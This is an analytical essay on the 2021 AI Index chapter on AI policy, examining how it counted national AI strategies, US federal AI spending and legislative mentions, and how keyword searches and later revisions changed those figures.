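# The 2021 AI Index chapter on AI policy: its counts of national strategies, US spending and legislative mentions

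## What the chapter was and what it set out to measure

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes the AI Index, a yearly report that compiles data on artificial intelligence, from research papers and technical benchmarks to investment, jobs and public policy. The first edition came out in 2017 and ran to about 60 pages, as its co-chair Raymond Perrault recalled at a Brookings event in Washington (*Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy*, 2026). The fourth edition, of March 2021, had seven chapters. The last, *AI Policy and National Strategies* (2021), was an attempt to measure what governments were doing about AI. It counted national AI strategies, added up US federal spending on AI, and counted references to AI in the US Congress and in the British and Canadian parliaments.

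The project grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a long-term Stanford study of the field. According to the staff pages of the AI Index (2021), Perrault, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, directed the fourth edition with Jack Clark, who was affiliated with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI. The steering committee had nine other members, Daniel Zhang edited the report and Saurabh Mishra managed the programme. Both of Clark's organisations appear in the chapter, and committee member James Manyika worked at McKinsey, whose research arm supplied the parliamentary counts.

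In 2020 the editors asked more than 140 readers in government, industry and academia what they should change. One request was for figures that could be compared between countries. The editors responded with more national data on economics and publications, and with what they called a thorough summary of different countries' AI strategies. The rest of the chapter is less useful to those readers, because its spending figures cover only the United States and its legislative counts cover only three countries. Public spending is also hard to compare because American and European grants pay for different things. Perrault told the Brookings audience in 2026 that an American research grant mostly pays for graduate students and perhaps a professor's summer salary, while European salaries run for twelve months.

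### The four parts and their suppliers

The chapter has four parts: national strategies, international collaboration, US public investment, and policymaking. The AI Index team assembled the first two from public sources. For most of the rest, it relied on outside suppliers with quite different rules for what counts as AI.

| What the chapter reports | Who supplied it | What makes an item count |
|---|---|---|
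| National AI strategies | AI Index team | The team's judgement, using government websites, an OECD database and news coverage |
| International bodies and agreements | AI Index team | The team's selection |
| US civilian research budget | NITRD, the federal computing research programme | The government's own accounting |
| US defence research budget | Bloomberg Government | More than a dozen keywords |
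| US government contracts | Bloomberg Government | More than 100 keywords and acronyms, plus official product codes |
| Bills, committee reports and research briefings in the US Congress | Bloomberg Government | A dozen keywords |
| Proceedings of the US, British and Canadian legislatures | McKinsey Global Institute | The phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" |
| Central bank communications | Liquidnet | Mentions of AI, with no search terms given |
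| US policy papers | HAI and AI Index team | Papers with recommendations on an AI policy issue, from a fixed list of organisations |

NITRD stands for Networking and Information Technology Research and Development. Bloomberg Government is a subscription service that organises federal budget and contract data for companies and lobbyists. The research briefings are reports that Congressional Research Service (CRS) staff write for members of Congress.

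The chapter reports US spending by fiscal year (FY), which is named for the year in which it ends, so FY 2021 ran from 1 October 2020 to 30 September 2021. Each budget figure is either the amount the administration requested from Congress or the amount Congress then enacted, which may be higher or lower. The editors had only requests for FY 2021, and they pointed out that the last bar in the defence chart therefore shows a request, while the earlier bars show enacted sums. That chart covers research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E), the part of the defence budget that pays for new technology.

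A Congress is a two-year term of the US legislature. The 115th covers 2017–18 and the 116th covers 2019–20. Bloomberg Government totals its documents by Congress, while McKinsey uses calendar years. A bill that has not passed by the end of a Congress lapses, and members who still want it must reintroduce it, so one proposal can count in the totals for two Congresses.

The part of the chapter on international collaboration lists groups, meetings and agreements but gives no totals. It names four expert groups: the Global Partnership on AI, which had 18 countries and the European Union as participants in December 2020; an OECD network; the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group; and a UNESCO group that was drafting a recommendation on AI ethics. It also lists three summits and meetings, including the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum of 13 countries under the US Department of Defense.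 The five bilateral entries, three of which involve India, range from signed agreements to expected ones. France and Germany had signed a road map for joint research, but the entry for India and Germany relies on an October 2019 news report that the two would probably sign an agreement, and gives no later outcome. The AI Index team observed that China preferred bilateral science agreements tied to its Belt and Road programme. None of those agreements is among the five entries, so counting the entries would understate China's collaboration.

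The team took its policy papers from organisations outside government that were based in the United States or had a sizeable presence there. It used papers from 2019 and 2020 and gave each one a primary and a secondary topic from a list of 17. Reports, briefs and blog posts qualified if they made clear recommendations to policymakers. The most common topics were innovation and technology, international affairs and security, and industry and regulation. Ethics, equity, privacy and law enforcement appeared mostly as secondary topics, and democracy was among the least common.

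The number of organisations is 42 in the text but 36 in the appendix. The appendix lists 27 think tanks and academic centres, nine civil society groups and six companies, a total of 42, so the lower figure probably leaves out the companies. This error does not affect the chart, but the choice of topic boundaries does. The team filed "human rights" under ethics and "disinformation" under communications and media, although either could have gone under democracy and raised its low ranking. HAI was also one of the 27 think tanks and academic centres, so it was classifying its own output along with that of the other organisations.

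Liquidnet's central bank data come from Prattle, a firm that automates investment research. Mentions of AI across 16 central banks rose to a peak of 1,020 in 2019 and then fell sharply in 2020. The editors put the fall down to the pandemic, which took over the banks' communications. That is a sensible reading, and it shows a general property of such counts: mentions of AI can drop because something more urgent came up, with no change in what anyone thinks of AI. (The chart by bank also gives Sweden's central bank two bars, one for "Sveriges Riksbank" and one for "Swedish Riksbank", so the 16 banks are really 15.)

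### What a count of records can indicate

At the start of the chapter's fourth part, the AI Index team called the number of congressional and parliamentary records on AI "an indicator of governmental interest in developing AI capabilities" and in legislating on the subject. The count combines these two interests, so a bill to fund AI research and a bill to stop the police using face recognition each add one to the same total. Opposition members also speak and introduce bills, so legislative records don't reflect only the government's interest. In the list of nine takeaways at the front of the whole AI Index, the claim became that AI had gained the attention of the US Congress, on the ground that the 116th Congress was the most AI-focused in history.

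Attention, intention, money and effect are separate things. Speeches are evidence of attention, meaning that politicians and officials are talking or thinking about AI. A published strategy is evidence of intention, meaning that they have stated what they want to do. An enacted budget is evidence of money, which is committed once a budget or a contract sets a sum aside. Effect means that something outside the documents has changed as a result, and none of the chapter's counts measures it.

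A law from the same months shows that attention and intention can come before money and effect. In January 2021 Congress passed a defence authorisation act with a large package of AI provisions. It created a White House office to coordinate AI research and a task force to plan a national research cloud, which would give academics access to computing power and data. In Stanford HAI's *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Michael Sellitto, the institute's deputy director and a member of the Index's steering committee, called it the most substantial set of AI provisions Congress had yet produced. He gave HAI some credit for the research cloud, but said it had no funding yet. Andrew Grotto, a Stanford fellow and former White House official, said in the same interview that what mattered was how well the Biden administration carried out the law.

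### Keyword search and its errors

Most of the chapter's US figures and all of its parliamentary ones rest on keyword searches. An analyst chooses a list of terms, and a document, budget line or contract counts as "AI" if its text contains one of them. This method takes little effort and applies the same rule to thousands of items, but it can count items unrelated to AI and miss items that involve it. For example, if the Department of Agriculture bought "AI supplies" for a dairy herd, meaning artificial insemination, a list that includes the abbreviation would record a purchase of artificial intelligence. If the Navy bought software that learns to pick out ships in satellite pictures, and the contract called it "automated image exploitation", a list without that phrase would miss it.

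If both kinds of error stayed constant, the trend would be right even where the level was wrong. But they probably changed, because the term came into fashion. Suppose there are 100 real AI contracts in each of two years. In the first year, the list matches 60 of them and 10 unrelated contracts, for a count of 70. By the second, sellers have learned to write "AI" wherever they can, so the list matches 90 real AI contracts and 60 unrelated ones, for a count of 150. The count has more than doubled, though the number of AI contracts has not changed. The count equals the true number, times the share of true cases that the list matches, divided by the share of matches that are genuine. When a word becomes popular, the list tends to match a larger share of true cases, and a smaller share of its matches tend to be genuine. Both changes raise the count.

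A budget item that is only partly AI, such as a drone with some AI software, may also add its whole cost to the total. The AI Index team gave this as one reason for the gap between its $5.0 billion keyword figure for defence and the Pentagon's own figure of $841 million. The team also warned that vendors may pad their contract applications with keywords. It printed neither Bloomberg Government's lists nor any error rate for them. The same edition did report accuracy for its data on scientific publications, where a change of indexing method had raised it from 80% to 84%.

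### The 2020 measurement paper

The Index's makers knew these problems well. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), which came out six months before the chapter, summarised a workshop that the AI Index held at Stanford in October 2019, with over 150 participants and more than 40 talks. It drew six central problems from the workshop, the first of which was "What is AI?" Mishra, Clark and Perrault wrote that the answer affects every later estimate of public and private investment, and that a widely accepted definition would make it easier for organisations to combine their data across sectors and countries. Participants in the economics session had trouble agreeing even on who is an AI practitioner and what is an AI company.

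Michael Page, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, spoke at the workshop about US government spending. According to Mishra and colleagues, he said that entries on USAspending.gov, the public database of federal grants and contracts, are often missing or mislabelled, and that many are described too briefly to show whether they involve AI. Agencies may also rebrand existing programmes with AI keywords, which inflates the apparent growth in AI spending. Comparisons between countries can mislead because government spending plays different roles in different countries. Page advised using several sources and checking them against each other. The 2021 editors partly followed this advice by presenting the Pentagon's own figure alongside the keyword total.

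In another talk, Evan Schnidman of Prattle presented counts of how often central banks and companies mention AI, and proposed an index to show which companies were using the technology "as opposed to merely talking about it". The 2021 chapter includes Prattle's count of mentions but no measure of use. Rachel Thomas of the University of San Francisco argued in her talk that any metric is only a proxy for what people care about, and cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The count of national strategies seems especially vulnerable to this, because a ministry can put its country on the map of AI strategies by publishing a document.

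### Presenting the findings to policymakers

The publicity included fewer of these cautions. Stanford HAI's launch announcement of 3 March, *The 2021 AI Index* (2021), presented government interest in AI as significant, citing billions of dollars in US spending and a threefold rise in mentions by "this Congress", meaning the 116th, which had ended two months earlier. Further down, the institute conceded that most government spending data is "inconsistently structured and frequently untrustworthy", and Clark called on governments to put more money into gathering data on AI.

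Over the following months HAI promoted the edition through two public events and five virtual briefings for policymakers and industry leaders, according to Stanford HAI's *2020–2021 Annual Report* (2022). Clark presented it at an HAI seminar on 31 March. The briefing closest to the chapter's subject, on 12 March, was open only to people with a congressional email address, according to the invitation, Stanford HAI's *AI in 2020*. Clark, Sellitto and two other members of the steering committee, Deep Ganguli and Terah Lyons, were to present the findings to congressional staff for an hour, take questions and ask for feedback. The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus and its Senate counterpart, groups of members with a particular interest in AI, co-hosted the briefing. Some of the people whose interest in AI the chapter had tried to measure were therefore helping to publicise its findings,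 and any bill or floor speech that came out of the briefing would add to the next count.

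## The count of national AI strategies

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) lists 32 governments that had published a national AI strategy by December 2020 and 22 more that were developing one. Five of the 32 published theirs in 2017, eight in 2018, 13 in 2019 and six in 2020. Of the 22 developing a strategy, six had reached public consultation and 16 had only announced a plan. For Israel, Kenya, Malaysia and Sri Lanka, the AI Index team's evidence of a plan was a single news article.

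The chapter calls all 32 "countries", but they include Taiwan and the European Union. Thirteen EU member states are also listed separately. As Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger noted in *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (2020), the EU's plan of December 2018 encouraged members to produce strategies by mid-2019. Seven of the 13 strategies from 2019 came from member states, so the plan probably explains part of that year's increase.

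### Deciding what is a strategy

To qualify, a policy document had to be mainly about AI and state the aim of supporting AI development while maximising its benefits for society. It didn't need a budget, a deadline or a responsible agency. The team excluded Brazil's E-Digital Strategy and Japan's Integrated Innovation Strategy as too broad. Japan still made the list with a separate AI strategy from 2017, but Brazil, whose AI strategy was in consultation, did not.

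The team applied the "mainly about AI" test loosely in places. It counted Colombia's National Policy for Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence, whose title names digital transformation alongside AI. It also counted Britain's AI Sector Deal of 2018, which was part of a general industrial strategy. The deal itself is about AI, so it meets the test, but later editions of the Index date Britain's strategy to 2021.

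The American AI Initiative of 2019 easily meets the definition of a national strategy, because the definition requires only an aim. The team counted it but complained that it "lacks specifics" on its timeline and on whether it would bring any additional research.

Mexico's inclusion is harder to defend. The chapter lists its strategy under 2018 as Latin America's first, links to a short agenda, and adds that the country was still working towards concrete AI policies. Bradley and colleagues, who reviewed strategies adopted before 1 January 2020, found that Mexico had written much of its strategy but not published it, because a change of government had delayed the release.

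Denmark and Belgium, by contrast, are missing from both the 32 and the 22, although they appear in the chapter's table of human rights in AI strategies, which comes from Bradley and colleagues. Denmark should have been counted, since it had published a strategy in 2019, as later editions of the Index record. Belgium's omission is debatable, because Bradley and colleagues accepted a Belgian document as a strategy adopted before 2020, but the Index's editors later dated the country's first strategy to 2022.

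### The money attached to the strategies

The team wrote full entries for 16 of the 32 strategies (those of G20 members, Estonia and Singapore) and only linked to the rest. Nine of the 16 entries give a sum of money.

| Strategy | Funding in the chapter | Period given |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | CAD 125 million ($97 million) | None |
| European Union | At least €1 billion a year for research, and at least €4.9 billion for the rest | No end date |
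| France | €1.5 billion ($1.8 billion) | To 2022 |
| Germany | €500 million in the 2019 budget, and €3 billion ($3.6 billion) for implementation | To 2025 |
| India | INR 7,000 crore ($949 million) | None |
| United Kingdom | £950 million ($1.3 billion) | None |
| Estonia | €10 million ($12 million) | To 2021 |
| Singapore | SGD 150 million ($113 million) | Five years from 2017 |
| South Korea | KRW 2.2 trillion ($2 billion) | None |
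| China, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, United States | "N/A" | – |

These sums are hard to compare because the chapter does not give a period for every one. Germany's €3 billion would come to about $510 million a year if spread evenly over 2019–25. The chapter gives no period for South Korea's $2 billion, which would come to $1 billion a year over two years or $200 million a year over ten, so it is unclear which country planned to spend faster.

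The sums also differ in what they pay for and how firm they are. Singapore's sum is for a research programme that began two years before its strategy, which mentions no funding. After India's 7,000 crore strategy, the IT ministry proposed its own national AI programme, at 400 crore. Italy's strategy, one of those still in consultation, had €1 billion through 2025, with another €1 billion hoped for from the private sector.

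Adding up the sums would be no better, because the EU plan records commitments by member states, so some French or German money may be counted twice. The conversions to dollars are also inconsistent. The team converted the EU's €4.9 billion to $5.4 billion, but at the rate it used for Germany, the figure would be nearly $6 billion.

"N/A" does not mean that a government spent nothing. The United States has that entry, although the same chapter puts its AI research budget in the billions. A month after the chapter came out, Galindo, Perset and Sheeka (2021) reported in an OECD paper, *An overview of national AI strategies and policies*, that governments often don't state their yearly AI research budgets and that nobody yet had a comprehensive method for comparing them.

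### Human rights in the strategies

Bradley and Wingfield worked at Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organisation, and Metzger at Stanford's Global Digital Policy Incubator. Canada's foreign ministry commissioned their review. They read every strategy adopted before 2020 that they could obtain in English, and interviewed seven human rights defenders and AI governance experts. Their sample covered 29 states and two regional strategies, one from the EU and one from the Nordic-Baltic states. The chapter gives 30 states, and adds the United States to those that mention privacy. Global Partners Digital's own *GPD and Stanford GDPi publish 2021 edition of report* (2021) puts the original sample at 25 strategies.

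Governments named the right to privacy most often, in 14 strategies. Equality or non-discrimination came next with 12, followed by the right to an effective remedy with four. Three strategies mentioned freedom of thought, expression and access to information, and only two, France's and Russia's, mentioned the right to work. Many others discussed AI's effect on jobs at length, but as an economic matter.

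Most of the strategies mentioned human rights, but mostly in passing and with little on how to protect them. The same governments could be quite specific about research investment and training. Stanford HAI, in an article on the review, reported that almost none of the strategies gave human rights more than "a polite nod". China is among the 14 that mention privacy, and Bradley and colleagues warned that a reference to privacy alone is not comparable to a human rights approach. They also suspected that some governments might include rights language to make a strategy look legitimate, with little desire to act on it.

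They singled out Denmark as an exception. The Danish government built its strategy around six ethical principles and tied them to actions, such as setting up a data ethics council and clarifying who is legally responsible when AI makes a mistake. The AI Index team left this strategy out of its count, although it is one of the most concrete in the review.

### Rival counts

Bradley and colleagues' sample can be compared directly with the chapter's list up to the end of 2019. By then the AI Index team had counted 24 states, excluding the EU and Taiwan, while the review had 29. The review includes Australia, Belgium, Denmark and Italy, whose strategies the team did not count as published. It omits Mexico, and it omits Poland only because Bradley and colleagues could find no English translation. Their definition was about as permissive as the team's. It required a government to have officially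 adopted the strategy, but not to fund it.

The OECD's count is far larger because it covers individual policies, about ten per country, while the AI Index team looked for one strategy document from each. Galindo and colleagues reported that the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, a public database, held more than 620 national AI policies from over 60 countries and the EU. The two sources also disagree about individual countries. Galindo and colleagues list Egypt among those that had recently launched a strategy, while the chapter doesn't mention an Egyptian strategy even as a plan. They also date Japan's strategy to 2018 rather than 2017, the chapter's date.

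Tim Dutton, who compiled an early online overview of national strategies, surveyed them in 2018 for CIFAR, the research institute that runs Canada's strategy. According to Bradley and colleagues, the survey sorted the contents of strategies into eight areas, including research, talent, skills and ethics. Most of these areas require something concrete, such as funding, a pilot programme or a new council. A strategy made up only of aims would add one to the AI Index's total but leave most of Dutton's areas empty. His method is better for comparing governments, though it takes much more reading.

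### The count in later editions

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) counts 62 strategies, almost double the total in the 2021 report, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counts 75. The 2023 report uses the same definition as the 2021 report, except that it no longer explicitly excludes broader digital strategies. Much of the growth, however, came from recounting strategies from earlier years.

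| Year of publication | 2021 edition | 2023 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2018 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 2019 | 13 | 26 | 24 |
| 2020 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| 2021 | – | 10 | 14 |
| 2022 | – | 2 | 6 |
| 2023 | – | – | 8 |
| Total | 32 | 62 | 75 |

The 2023 edition lists 50 strategies for 2017–20, the years that the 2021 chapter covered, up from 32 in that chapter. It drops the EU and Taiwan and moves Britain to 2021, but adds 21 countries. Eleven of these, including Argentina, Cyprus and Uruguay, were on the 2021 list of strategies in development and now have dates of 2020 or earlier. The other ten, including Denmark, Egypt, Greece and Mauritius, were on neither the published nor the in-development list in 2021. Five of the ten are African. In 2021 the team had found no published strategy from Africa.

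The later list isn't always more reliable. It dates the strategies of Egypt and Uruguay to 2019, but Bradley and colleagues, writing in early 2020, described both countries as still developing theirs. The 2023 edition dates Australia's strategy to 2018 and Kenya's to 2019, while the 2024 edition moves Australia's to 2021 and puts Kenya back among the countries still developing one. The 2024 edition also lists a 2020 strategy for North Korea and none for South Korea, which is almost certainly a mistake. The editors warned in both years that they might have missed some strategies.

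Counts for the most recent years are too low because the team takes time to find new documents. The 2023 edition reported that two countries had released strategies in 2022, but a year later the figure was six. Similarly, the 2021 chapter counted six new strategies for 2020, a figure later revised to 14. The chapter showed the number of new strategies falling by more than half between 2019 and 2020. Later lists also show a fall, but a smaller one from a much higher peak.

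Other publications still repeated the count. Digital Watch's *Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence launches 2023 edition* reported the figure of 62. Our World in Data's *AI Policy (AI Index, 2023)* (2023) turned the list into a dataset and kept the editors' statement that strategies help to gauge how far countries prioritise "the management and regulation of AI technologies". That is an odd use for the data, since the definition is based on whether a government wants to support AI, and a strategy with nothing on regulation can qualify.

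The overview of the policy chapter in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) does not mention national strategies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers them again, using data from the consultancy Oxford Insights and a map instead of the running total. The map starts in 2019, two years after Canada's strategy, so it does not continue the old series. The editors found that more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies. They list Mexico's strategy as under development, although the 2021 chapter gave it a publication date eight years earlier.

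The 2026 AI Index also tells readers to treat the data as "policy intent rather than actual progress", because it records what governments have published, not how well they have carried it out. The same limit applied to the 32 strategies counted in 2021, but that year's chapter did not include the warning.

### Whether governments carried out their strategies

Some strategies are easier to check because they set specific targets. China set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, the last of which is to be the world's main centre of AI innovation. Saudi Arabia promised to train 20,000 data and AI specialists by 2030 and to attract $20 billion in investment. But Bradley and colleagues found that strategies often lacked clear goals and measures of success, a criticism the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung had also made in 2018. Their interviewees from civil society wanted to use strategies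 to hold governments to their promises, which is difficult without specific commitments.

The 2021 chapter lists progress reports for a few countries. Germany published an interim report in November 2019, and the United States published its first annual report in February 2020. In Canada, CIFAR reported substantial growth in the country's AI sector in November 2020. These reports are useful records of activity but weak evidence of success, because they come from the bodies responsible for the strategies. Growth in a country's AI sector may also have little to do with its strategy, since AI was growing in countries without one.

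Public spending is a more independent check, though so far a poor one. For the 2026 edition, the AI Index team added up public contracts for AI in Europe from 2013 to 2024. It found $1.6 billion in Britain, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. Germany's total is about a seventh of the $3.6 billion it had set aside for its strategy up to 2025. But the European data leave out grants, which made up more than three-quarters of the public AI spending the team found in the United States, so Germany may have spent most of its money on research grants.

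## The measures of US federal spending on AI

A government can publish an AI strategy at little cost, but spending on AI leaves it less money for other things. Stanford HAI's 2021 chapter tracked three kinds of US federal spending on AI: civilian research budgets, defence research budgets, and contracts with private suppliers. These overlap because agencies pay for some of their research through contracts, so adding them up would count some money twice.

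Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) raised all three totals for FY 2020, and the next two editions also changed data suppliers or definitions. The table shows each edition's figures in billions of dollars.

| Measure | 2021 edition | 2022 edition | 2023 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian research, FY 2020 | 1.1 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Civilian research, FY 2021 | 1.5 (request) | 1.53 | 1.75 | 1.53 |
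| Defence research by keyword, FY 2020 | 5.0 | 8.68 | – | – |
| Defence research by keyword, FY 2021 | 5.0 (request) | 9.26 | – | – |
| Defence department's own figure, FY 2021 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Contracts, FY 2020 | 1.84 | 1.97 | 2.41 (with grants) | 2.47 (with grants) |
| Contracts, FY 2021 | – | 1.79 | 2.70 (with grants) | 2.59 (with grants) |

### Civilian research

The civilian figures come from the agencies' own accounting. In February 2019 an executive order launched the American AI Initiative, which required agencies to prioritise AI in their budget requests and to report their AI spending in a standard way. The first such report, the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019), put the request for FY 2020 at $973.5 million. It omitted the Department of Defense and its research agency, DARPA. This was a large omission,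 since DARPA had announced a multi-year AI programme worth $2 billion in 2018, according to the trade publication AIwire (2019).

NITRD sorts computing research by its main subject, and its AI total has two parts. "Core AI" is research mainly about AI, such as general methods for machine vision. The "AI crosscut" is AI work inside programmes with another main subject, such as robotics, data management or cybersecurity. For example, the Energy Department's Office of Science requested $119.5 million for AI in FY 2020, of which $71 million was core AI and the rest came from two areas of high-performance computing (Federal Budget IQ, 2019). For FY 2021, NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* lists $912 million of core AI and $590.5 million of crosscut, which make up the chapter's $1.5 billion. Nearly 40% of the total therefore depends on agencies' estimates of how much of some other programme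 is AI.

The chapter described the FY 2021 request as almost 55% higher than the FY 2020 request. The administration made the same comparison in the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2021 Budget* (2020), and a White House statement called the FY 2020 request a benchmark for later years. But Congress and the agencies had already raised the FY 2020 figure to about $1.1 billion, and the FY 2021 request was 34.4% above that. Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022* noted that Congress often sets spending without much regard to what a president requests. According to the 2022 edition, the next administration's request for FY 2022 was $1.67 billion, which was about 72% above the benchmark and short of the promised doubling.

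Advocates of more spending also used these numbers. The Hill's opinion article *Why we need to invest more in AI* called the $973 million "not enough". Five years later, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2024), a policy group, cited NITRD's AI figures in a white paper warning of China's rising public spending on research.

The 2022 edition raised the FY 2020 figure from $1.1 billion to $1.43 billion, probably because the earlier NITRD supplement had only estimates for that year, while the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021) had actual spending. The split between core and crosscut doesn't explain the rise by itself, since both totals appear to include both parts. But the crosscut gives agencies the most room to change what they count as AI, and an order to prioritise AI gave them a reason to count generously.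 The revision matters more for the trend than for the level. Measured from $1.43 billion, spending grew by only 7% in FY 2021, to $1.53 billion.

The split distorts the start of the series. Stanford HAI reported in 2022 that civilian spending was about 2.7 times its FY 2018 level, but according to a footnote, no crosscut data exist for FY 2018. Some of the apparent doubling from $0.56 billion in FY 2018 to $1.11 billion in FY 2019 must therefore come from adding the crosscut.

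The 2023 edition raised the figure for FY 2021 again, to $1.75 billion, which made the $1.73 billion for FY 2022 a slight decline. FedScoop's *Federal gov spending on AI hit $3.3B in fiscal 2022* reported the decline. IEEE Spectrum, covering the same edition, reported a rise of 13.1%, which is the increase from the old FY 2021 figure to the new FY 2022 figure. Perrault, the Index's co-director, told the magazine that the numbers had been hard to obtain.

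A year later Stanford HAI put FY 2021 back at $1.53 billion and reported a request of $1.87 billion for FY 2024. The two figures measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how much spending grew. The agency breakdown for FY 2024 adds up to $1.87 billion only with DARPA and the rest of the defence department included, and they make up nearly a third of it. The FY 2024 figure also leaves out the crosscut, which the FY 2021 figure included. NITRD put the whole FY 2024 request at $3.09 billion, which ExecutiveGov (2024), a news site on federal contracting, reported as $1.9 billion of core AI and $1.2 billion of crosscut. The civilian requests for core AI are more comparable, and they rose from $912 million for FY 2021 to about $1.28 billion for FY 2024, or 40% in three years.

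### Defence research

Bloomberg Government's keywords matched 305 of the 7,057 budget lines in the Pentagon's RDT&E request for FY 2021. These lines totaled $5.0 billion, about six times the department's own figure of $841 million.

Stanford HAI's drone example could account for the gap. If a $100 million drone programme included $10 million of AI software, the keyword search would add $100 million to the total, while counting only the software would add $10 million. If this overcounting explained the whole gap, AI would make up about 17% of the cost of the 305 lines.

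The five largest programmes on the list support the explanation. They total $1.03 billion, more than the department's figure for all its AI research. Two are clearly about AI: Project Maven ($250.1 million), which brings AI into military systems, and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center ($132.1 million). But the list also includes a programme to counter weapons of mass destruction ($265.2 million) and one that provides the military with supercomputers ($99.6 million), and most of that money probably paid for work other than AI.

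But the department's figure of $841 million may be too low. According to the chapter, DARPA alone was investing $568.4 million in AI research in FY 2021. That would leave $273 million for the rest of the department, less than Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center were due to receive together. NITRD later put DARPA's core AI research for that year at $412 million, which would leave just about enough for both. The chapter does not explain how the Pentagon arrived at its total, so the true sum could be well above $841 million but still far below $5.0 billion.

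The keyword total had also grown very quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* found $4 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's FY 2020 request. The same search of the FY 2019 request had found $1.4 billion, in 123 activities. The FY 2020 request had 92 new AI activities, worth $1 billion, which leaves $1.6 billion of growth to explain. Either the budgets of the activities that matched in FY 2019 more than doubled in a year, or AI had been added to the descriptions of many existing programmes. The second explanation seems more likely for much of the money.

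In the 2022 edition, the figure for FY 2021 rose from $5.0 billion to $9.26 billion, from 500 programmes. Its appendix gives $5.9 billion for the same 500 programmes, and the difference is not explained. New money from Congress can't be the main reason for the increase. The same five programmes still topped the list, but their combined funding had fallen to $974 million. The total for FY 2020 also rose, from $5.0 billion to $8.68 billion, although Congress had settled that year's budget before the 2021 edition came out. Bloomberg Government probably used a broader set of keywords or applied the old ones to more text.

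These revisions are much larger than the yearly changes. The 2022 edition reported growth of $0.58 billion (6.68%) between FY 2020 and FY 2021, but it revised the FY 2020 figure by $3.68 billion, more than six times as much. The Pentagon's own figure fell from $927 million to $841 million over the same years. It is therefore unclear whether defence spending on AI research went up or down.

For FY 2022 the keyword total was $10.0 billion, eleven times the department's figure of $874 million, up from six times previously. The editors gave a new example, a cyber defence project whose staff and operating costs count as AI. In 2023 they dropped the keyword total and kept only the department's figure, a request of $1.1 billion for FY 2023. This change of measure made the headline number for defence AI research fall by almost 90% between the two editions.

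Official figures also differ. The 2024 edition reports that the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research in FY 2024, while the NITRD data in the same chapter show $596 million for the department, including DARPA. The NITRD figure covers only core AI, which may explain part of the difference.

### Contracts

The contract figures cover goods and services that agencies buy from companies. Bloomberg Government added up unclassified transactions that it found using product codes and a keyword search of titles and descriptions. The total for FY 2020 was $1.8 billion, six times the total five years earlier. The Department of Defense accounted for $1.4 billion, followed by NASA with $139 million and the Department of Homeland Security with $112 million.

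Stanford HAI warned that vendors have good reason to pad their applications with keywords. If a company bidding to modernise an agency's records mentions machine learning, and the agency copies that phrase into the contract description, the search counts the whole contract. Officials' own wording can have the same effect. The defence department's largest AI contract of 2021, worth $70 million, was for vehicle prototypes, and its title lists lighter vehicles and energy storage alongside autonomous driving.

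The chapter compared the $1.8 billion in AI contracts with $682 billion in all federal contracts and concluded that AI "represents 0.25% of government spending". This is wrong because the $682 billion covers only contracts. Total government spending, which also includes pensions, health programmes and interest on the national debt, is several times larger, and AI contracts were well under 0.1% of it. The 0.25% is also slightly low as a share of contracts, since the chart's figure of $1.837 billion comes to 0.27%.

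The 2021 AI Index also stated that contract spending showed "no sign of slowing down" and that the defence department's share was expected to grow. The next edition put the total at $1.97 billion for FY 2020 and $1.79 billion for FY 2021, a fall of 9%. Defence contracts fell to $1.14 billion. That edition has its own dating error. Its text gives $5.20 billion as the defence department's spending on AI contracts since 2018, but the chart gives this as the sum for 2000–21. The chart must be right, because the text's figures for defence and NASA together exceed what the whole government spent on AI contracts from 2018 to 2021.

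An independent estimate shows AI spending rising in FY 2021 rather than falling. The 2023 AI Index replaced Bloomberg Government's figures with those of Govini, a company that tracks federal spending. Govini classified awards with a machine learning model instead of a fixed list of keywords. It found that AI spending rose from $2.41 billion in FY 2020 to $2.70 billion in FY 2021 and $3.28 billion in FY 2022. But Govini included grants and "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of award that agencies often use for prototypes, so its total could rise even if contract spending fell.

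That difference was easy to miss because the editors presented the figures under the heading of contract spending. FedScoop reported that spending on AI contracts had grown nearly 2.5 times since 2017, to $3.3 billion, but only $2.05 billion of this was for contracts, and $1.15 billion was for grants.

Outsiders also can't easily see why a trained model counts an award as AI. The 2024 edition noted "minor adjustments" to Govini's method. Its total for FY 2022 was only 3% lower than the previous edition's, but "decision science", previously the largest category at $1.19 billion, had disappeared, and the figure for machine learning had more than doubled, from $0.41 billion to $0.88 billion. This suggests that the breakdown by technology is unstable, even though the total may be fairly stable.

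### Public investment in the 2025 and 2026 editions

The 2025 edition compared spending across countries instead of covering the US alone. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) ranked the United States first in 2023, with $831 million of public spending on AI contracts. Govini's figure for contracts in FY 2023 was $1.68 billion, about twice as much. The fiscal year starts only three months before the calendar year, too little to explain the gap, so the new method must have counted fewer contracts as AI.

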